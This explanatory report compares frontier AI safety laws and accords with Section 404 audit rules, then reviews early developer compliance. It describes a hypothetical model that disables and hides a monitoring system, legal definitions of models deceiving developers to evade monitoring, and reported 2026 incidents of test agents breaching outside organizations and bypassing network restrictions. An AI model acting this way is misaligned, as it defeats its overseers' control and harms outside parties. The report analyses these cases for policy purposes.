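California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

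The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

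A large developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework, and must also implement it and comply with it. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten matters. They include:

- the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that apply;
- how the developer reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
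- its use of outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, from theft or tampering;
- how it responds to serious incidents, and who makes sure that staff follow the framework.

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

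Some information goes only to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

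Suppose a large developer finishes a model in March, starts using it on the company's own software in April and releases it in June. In May the model disables a monitoring system and hides having done so. The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services, and its next quarterly summary should cover any assessment it made of the model's internal use. Both documents are exempt from California's public records law. The public gets no report on this model until June, and may learn of the incident only through the anonymized annual summary that the Office must produce from 2027.

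SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is not a violation. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law even if no harm results. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation.

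Because no auditor inspects the company, the state depends heavily on employees to reveal violations. Developers may not punish safety staff for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

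### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation that authorities can request, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must test their models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

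The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) specifies documents that providers can use to meet their duties under Article 55. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the European Commission that it meets those duties in another adequate way. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess risks, what levels of risk it will accept and who is responsible for what. Before it puts a model on the market, it sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report describing the test results and safeguards.

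The Model Report must also contain a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. California requires no such argument, so a developer there can summarize its tests and their results without stating that the model is safe enough to release.

The Code generally requires independent outside evaluators to test the model as well. A provider can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. These evaluators examine what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up, but not whether the company followed its framework over the year. For that, the Code asks signatories to assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to give the board assurance about the risk process, with external assurance added "as appropriate".

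The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

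### How these duties compare with Section 404

| | Section 404 and related rules | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management's statement | Yearly conclusion that controls are or are not effective | Framework and summaries of risk assessments, with no overall conclusion | Model Report arguing that the model's systemic risks are acceptable |
| Outside check | Auditor attestation, unless the company is exempt | None required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions; no required yearly audit of compliance |
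| Agreed standard | A recognized framework, usually COSO, and PCAOB standards for the auditor | The developer's own framework, covering ten required matters | The Code sets the process; the developer sets its own limits on acceptable risk |
| Public result | Management's conclusion and the auditor's opinion | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports where needed to manage risk; the AI Office gets fuller versions |
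| Inspector of the checkers | PCAOB | None | No equivalent, though the Commission can evaluate models itself |
| Personal liability | Executives certify the reports and can go to prison for willfully false certification | None in the act; the developer pays the penalty | None in the Act; the provider pays the fine |

A large developer under SB 53 is treated much like an exempt company under Section 404. It assesses its own safeguards and publishes the results, and no outsider has to verify them. In some ways SB 53 requires less. It has no equivalent of a material weakness, so a developer never has to conclude publicly that its safeguards are inadequate, as an exempt company sometimes must. An outside auditor also still examines an exempt company's financial statements and may notice weak controls in the process.

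SB 53 is stricter in another respect. Section 404 lets a company keep poor controls as long as it discloses them, whereas a developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates SB 53. The Attorney General can enforce this without waiting for a catastrophe or proving that anyone was hurt.

Under SB 53, the developer decides what its framework promises. One developer might commit to let an outside laboratory test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to delay release until the tests are finished. Another might write that it will "consider external testing where appropriate". If both then release a model without any outside test, the first has violated SB 53 and the second probably hasn't, even though the two models may be equally dangerous.

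A developer can also change its promises. The first company could delete the sentence about the laboratory, and it would then have 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification. The act therefore appears to let it release the model before the public learns of the change. Investors, journalists and its own staff might object to the published reasons, but the act sets no minimum that the new version must meet.

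Public companies, like AI developers, write their own rules, but someone has to judge whether a company's accounting controls would catch a material error. If the pump company raised the threshold for its review of quarter-end sales from $50,000 to $500,000, the controller could follow the new rule perfectly and the auditor could still find a material weakness if a $3 million error could get through. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to make a similar judgment about a developer's thresholds and safeguards.

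California has reasonable grounds for letting each developer write its own framework. When Congress passed Section 404, accountants already had the COSO framework and decades of practice in measuring errors in dollars. AI researchers have no comparably settled way to measure how close a model is to enabling a biological attack, and a test written into law could soon be out of date. SB 53 makes developers describe how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice, so the frameworks could become more demanding as those standards improve. But the legislature also stated in the act that reporting should be "mandatory, standardized, and objective", and letting each company write its own framework does much less to make reporting standardized or objective than to make it mandatory.

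### State moves toward outside audits

Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the act follows the same template as the California and New York laws, with very similar definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

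The Illinois law adds a yearly independent third-party audit for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later. The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law also regulates auditors' access and requires developers to retain and publish audit results, according to *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary on the bill-tracking site LegiScan.

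Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to independent verification. But the audit verifies only compliance. In the earlier example, an auditor should catch the first developer skipping its promised laboratory test, but may have nothing to report about the second. In accounting terms, a compliance audit tests whether a control operates, but may not test whether it is well designed.

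New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not require audits. As amended in 2026, it largely follows SB 53, but developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours rather than SB 53's 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed state oversight of the private bodies that check AI developers. SB 813, as introduced, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm its system caused. That protection would have encouraged developers to volunteer for certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and meet independence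 rules, and letting the public report auditors' misconduct. These proposals addressed the row of the table that is blank for SB 53. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025, and in July 2026 Latham & Watkins found no analog to the Illinois audit duty in California law.

### The FRONTIER Act

The proposal closest to Section 404 is the US House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create two outside checks, one on whether a developer follows its framework and one on whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

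The compliance check would apply to large developers, which the bill defines mainly by their spending of at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, along with revenue above $50 million. Each would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real authority. The lead auditor would sign the report, and the developer would have 30 days to publish it with redactions.

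Very large developers, with at least $10 billion of such spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over three years, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization". It would report at least every six months on whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines acceptable as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is much looser than the definition of a material weakness. An accountant can compare a possible $8 million error with a $3 million threshold, but a verifier would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

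The verifier would have to list any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" it found. The government and the developer would receive the report at the same time, so the developer could discuss findings with the verifier beforehand but could not negotiate the wording of the final version before the government saw it.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, in a role somewhat like the PCAOB's. The Under Secretary could revoke a license if a verifier departed materially from its approved methods or lost its independence. A verifier would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act. In the auditor incentive model, this rule raises L, the auditor's loss from missing a weakness that later surfaces. But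 the exception protects a verifier that lists every conceivable problem, which might make the reports less useful.

This licensing would not cover the auditors who check compliance each year. They would need to show competence and have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but the bill does not provide for regular inspection of their work.

The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks. A promise to "consider" testing might then no longer be enough, depending on how specific the regulations were. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, and the theft of model weights would count as an incident even if no one was hurt. The ban on false statements would be narrower than California's, covering only inaccuracies that a developer knowingly puts in a transparency report.

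Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, so a developer that lacked a required framework for a month could owe about $30 million. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce could temporarily suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

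Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral that day to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Then Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the bill will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed by then.

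### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Its structure is strikingly like that of financial reporting after 2002. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agreed to:

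- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that stop it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor.

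All four correspond to parts of a public company's oversight, namely its accounting controls, internal auditors, outside auditor and audit committee. The accord also includes an outside check that SB 53 lacks.

The accord leaves out most of what gives the accounting version its force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The four commitments do not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, so a developer could receive the equivalent of an adverse opinion and only its board would know. No body inspects the auditors, and a company that drops the commitments breaks no law. The phrase "operating as intended" has the same problem as a compliance audit, because a control can operate as intended and still be too weak. The signatories did write that it "may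 make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves.

### Whether federal law will override the states

As of early December 2026, no federal statute has overridden the state laws on frontier AI, but the Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Several other steps under the order then stalled, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws it considers too burdensome, and argued that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already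 overrides some state AI laws.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission can cancel a state law. The measures could still harm the states, because a court could accept one of the administration's arguments.

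The FRONTIER Act could override these state laws directly. Its July version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress had passed the July version, it might have replaced the Illinois audit requirement with a similar federal one before the first audit began.

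Trahan's outline of November 19 would reverse much of this. Under "floor preemption", a state law that protects the public better than the federal one would survive. The revised text was still unpublished on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would have to decide which law protects better, which may not be obvious. Illinois can fine a repeat offender $3 million, while the July bill allowed $1 million a day. But Illinois uses revenue to determine which developers need an audit, and the bill mainly uses spending, so each could cover a company the other misses.

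Industry mainly objects to having to follow several sets of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December 1 panel where Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said the aim should be a consistent national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wanted to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but opposed broad preemption. He particularly opposed a three-year ban on state rules, saying three years is "a lifetime in AI". The July summary of the FRONTIER Act contains no such time limit. Saxena attributes the three-year term to the larger draft package from which Obernolte and Trahan split off the bill.

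## The first evidence on how AI developers comply

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules in August, so the evidence on compliance covers less than a year and about a dozen companies. Nobody can yet count failures the way accounting researchers count restatements. Outsiders can read developers' frameworks, follow a few disputes over whether a developer followed its own framework, and look at what developers did after their models caused trouble.

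### New documents beside the old ones

Many leading developers had a framework before any law required one. Twenty companies had promised to write one under commitments that began at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law mirror existing industry practice. A developer could therefore satisfy much of SB 53 by describing what it already did, so a new document is weak evidence that the developer changed its practices.

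Anthropic was the first major developer to detail how it would comply with the law, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a new Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary policy. On May 28, 2026, nearly five months after the law took effect, OpenAI (2026) similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

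This split lets a company promise more than the law requires without risking a fine if it falls short. But it also means California's attorney general probably can't enforce the more ambitious promises.

The frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to comply with the law cover a wide range of risks. Anthropic's compliance framework lists cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Its voluntary policy covers only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. OpenAI's compliance framework has nearly the same list as Anthropic's, which suggests that both companies worked from the legal texts.

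OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines some thresholds specifically but is vague about what happens when a model reaches them. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second weapons tier, for instance, if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. But OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and has no tiers yet for manipulation.

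OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it doesn't tie specific safeguards to risk tiers, and it says only that it "may" consult outside experts. The framework assigns responsibility to two OpenAI companies and the board of the Irish one, but it names no executive who answers for a given risk. The legal department oversees changes to the text. If a company wrote a financial control this way, an auditor would struggle to say what the controller had to do each month.

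### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it had to pause development and release. It dropped the pause requirement on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, compares the two versions. The table shows the main changes.

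| | Earlier versions | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | A pause, with an exception if a competitor was reaching the threshold without equivalent safeguards | No commitment to pause; Anthropic publishes its assessment of the risk and its reasons for going ahead |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that can compress two years of AI progress into one |
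| Protection of model weights against theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Person in charge | Responsible Scaling Officer | The same |
| Outside check | Yearly review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | The same, plus outside review of risk reports in narrow circumstances |

Anthropic (2026) explains that its thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether it was, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time such a trial ends.

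Anthropic had also expected governments to have acted by now, but they mostly haven't. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later models may be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of protection against theft "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful competitors would take the lead.

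Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Executives have the same incentive when they decide whether a control weakness is "material". Removing this incentive from Anthropic's policy may make its risk reports more honest.

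Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to view it more positively, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but say that it still largely evaluates itself. Section 404 lets a company carry on despite a serious weakness if it discloses the weakness. Anthropic may now do the same, but unlike such a company, it also defines what counts as serious.

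Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so nobody will find out whether it would have paused. Anthropic says it did change its conduct at lower levels to comply with the old policy. It built automated filters against dangerous biological and chemical requests and began using the stricter safeguards in May 2025.

In December 2025 Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' transparency commitments couldn't be "abandoned quietly". Two months later it abandoned its own best-known commitment, the pause. That commitment was in its voluntary policy, so SB 53's duty to publish and justify changes probably didn't apply, but Anthropic publicly explained the change anyway. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, compared with four in the previous 29 months.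 Frequent revision may mean that the company takes its policy seriously, but it also gives outsiders less time to check whether the company follows any one version.

### Grades for frameworks

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study was done for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

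A company that copied the other eleven's best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent. The gap between the median score and the combined best practices was widest for governance, at 20 percent versus 75 percent. Companies could close much of this gap by borrowing from one another. For risk analysis, even the combined best practices reached only 28 percent, probably because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

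All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, usually because they relied on words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its commitments. But they scored only whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good or whether staff followed it, so a company could raise its score considerably through better writing alone.

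The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. An outside panel of experts reads public evidence and the companies' survey answers. The table gives the safety framework grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026). The 2026 index used evidence up to June 3.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
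|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

Of the five American developers, two improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. Their average rose from 1.90 to 1.94 on the Institute's scale, where a C is worth 2.0. The average for the three Chinese developers in both editions, which mainly answer to Chinese rules, rose from 0.23 to 0.47 because Alibaba Cloud moved from an F to a D-. Grades for eight companies over seven months can't show SB 53's effect. A naive comparison of the two groups, like the comparisons at the $75 million threshold, would suggest that the law had held the American frameworks back.

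The panel's comments are more informative than the averages. Its members said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause near dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The Institute also found that five American developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. We would expect box-ticking compliance to produce longer documents with the same gaps. But Google DeepMind's update added coverage of misalignment and of models used inside the company, which the Institute counted as progress.

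Both sets of graders depended on what companies chose to disclose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public documents can't settle whether a developer keeps its promises, because important details are legitimately confidential. Readers usually also can't tell whether a developer softened or left out a bad test result.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

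OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. Within a week the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the release violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework, which requires special safeguards for models with a "High" cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

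OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report published with the model, states that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) lists protections against misuse that came with the rating, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities. The Midas Project complained that the separate safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself seemed to be missing.

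OpenAI replied that its framework required them only for a model that combined High cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group.

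Critics weren't persuaded. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI's precautionary rating is a sign of substantive compliance, because it brought restrictions that the company could have avoided by waiting for proof. Its defense is less reassuring, because OpenAI interpreted its own rule in its own favor, in a document it published on the day the rule would have applied. The interpretation may still be correct. But when a company and its auditor disagree about a material weakness, they share a definition of the term, and inspectors may later read the file. OpenAI's interpretation had no such reviewer, and as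 Stelling and colleagues observed before the dispute, it is unclear what legally counts as a violation.

The written framework did make the complaint possible, since the Midas Project could compare a specific rule with a specific release. A similar complaint would be harder to make now because OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 document, which has no rule requiring these safeguards at a given cyber tier.

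### What regulators have done

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that California would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint fits this prediction. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

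No lawsuit under SB 53 seems to have become public since then. The attorney general may agree with OpenAI's interpretation, may be investigating slowly, or may lack the staff to judge a dispute about model autonomy. The lack of public lawsuits could therefore reflect either good compliance or weak enforcement.

The European Commission moved faster. By August 26, less than four weeks after its powers began, it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, asking what they had done about safety and security and how they trained their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

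The Commission didn't name the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it hadn't contacted every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Those providers may have answered the same questions earlier or been treated more leniently.

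An information request is not an accusation. The answers are more documents that developers write about themselves, and their value depends on what officials do with them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the Commission can obtain access to models, so it can check the answers much as PCAOB inspectors check working papers.

### Models that reached outside systems during tests

The catastrophes that SB 53 targets are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence of whether frameworks reduce the risk. If, to use invented numbers, the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 2 percent without frameworks and 1 percent with them, a year without one would be almost equally likely either way (98 versus 99 percent). Smaller failures are more informative, and several developers disclosed some in 2026.

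In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

Both developers' legal frameworks had named the relevant risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's, published about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, also lists isolated environments with restricted network access as a default security measure. In accounting terms, the failure looks mostly like a deficiency in operation, because a written control existed but didn't work. There may also have been a deficiency in design, because OpenAI's framework applies its risk assessments to models used internally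 only "in some cases", which could leave out some internal tests.

The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face therefore disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew of its own role, much as many companies admitted weak controls only after a restatement. OpenAI published the detailed report on August 26. At Anthropic, more than three months may have passed between the first breach and the disclosure, but that interval includes both the time taken to notice the breach and the time taken to report it.

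These dates don't show whether either company met California's 15-day deadline. Reports to the state are confidential, and the deadline may not have applied, because companies don't have to report most incidents that hurt nobody.

Both companies then took steps that delayed their work and probably cost them money. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behavior. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A company that only wanted complete paperwork would have had little reason to pause training.

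But on September 20 an OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused other work with its most capable models. A similar weakness had come back within about two months. In a company's accounts, that would suggest the first repair was incomplete. OpenAI did disclose this incident within five days, so it may have become better at noticing such problems.

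It is also hard to attribute the pauses to the documentation duties. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and OpenAI would have faced angry customers, possible lawsuits and questions from Congress even without a law requiring it to publish a framework.

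## What the accounting record predicts for AI documentation duties

Section 404 is one of the best-studied precedents for the new AI laws, and several writers have proposed copying it. In *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times, 2026), law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues for similar assessments and outside audits of AI developers' most important safety controls. Whether these would make models safer or only add paperwork depends partly on how closely frontier AI resembles accounting.

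### How far the comparison holds

Accountants can measure errors in dollars, but AI researchers have no settled measure of how dangerous a model is. They also haven't agreed on what a rigorous audit involves, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* This makes box-ticking more likely, because an auditor who can't say whether a safeguard is good enough can still confirm that the paperwork exists. The lack of a checklist lets good evaluators search for unexpected failures, as hired hackers do when they test a company's network, but it also lets lazy evaluators do less.

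Thousands of companies file control reports, while only about a dozen developers publish frameworks. A regulator can study a dozen companies closely, which makes box-ticking harder. But having so few clients makes private auditors more tempted to accept box-ticking, since a firm with five equal clients loses a fifth of its revenue if one leaves. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard to show what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Developers are also helping to pay for the supply of assessors. Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to expand that supply.

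With so few developers, it is also hard to learn which rules work, so a useless requirement could stay in force for a long time. Suppose each of six developers has a 20 percent chance of a serious incident in a given year, and a new rule cuts this to 10 percent. The chance of a year without an incident rises from 26 to 53 percent, so one such year would be weak evidence that the rule had helped.

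AI models also change much faster than accounting controls. Frontier developers release major models roughly every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, a developer could release three between yearly audits. Gomez, Buick and colleagues expect findings about a model's behavior to go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering ways around its safeguards. Findings about who can approve a release last much longer. Yearly audits are therefore more likely to become box-ticking for model tests than for governance. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to include the conditions under which it stops being valid.

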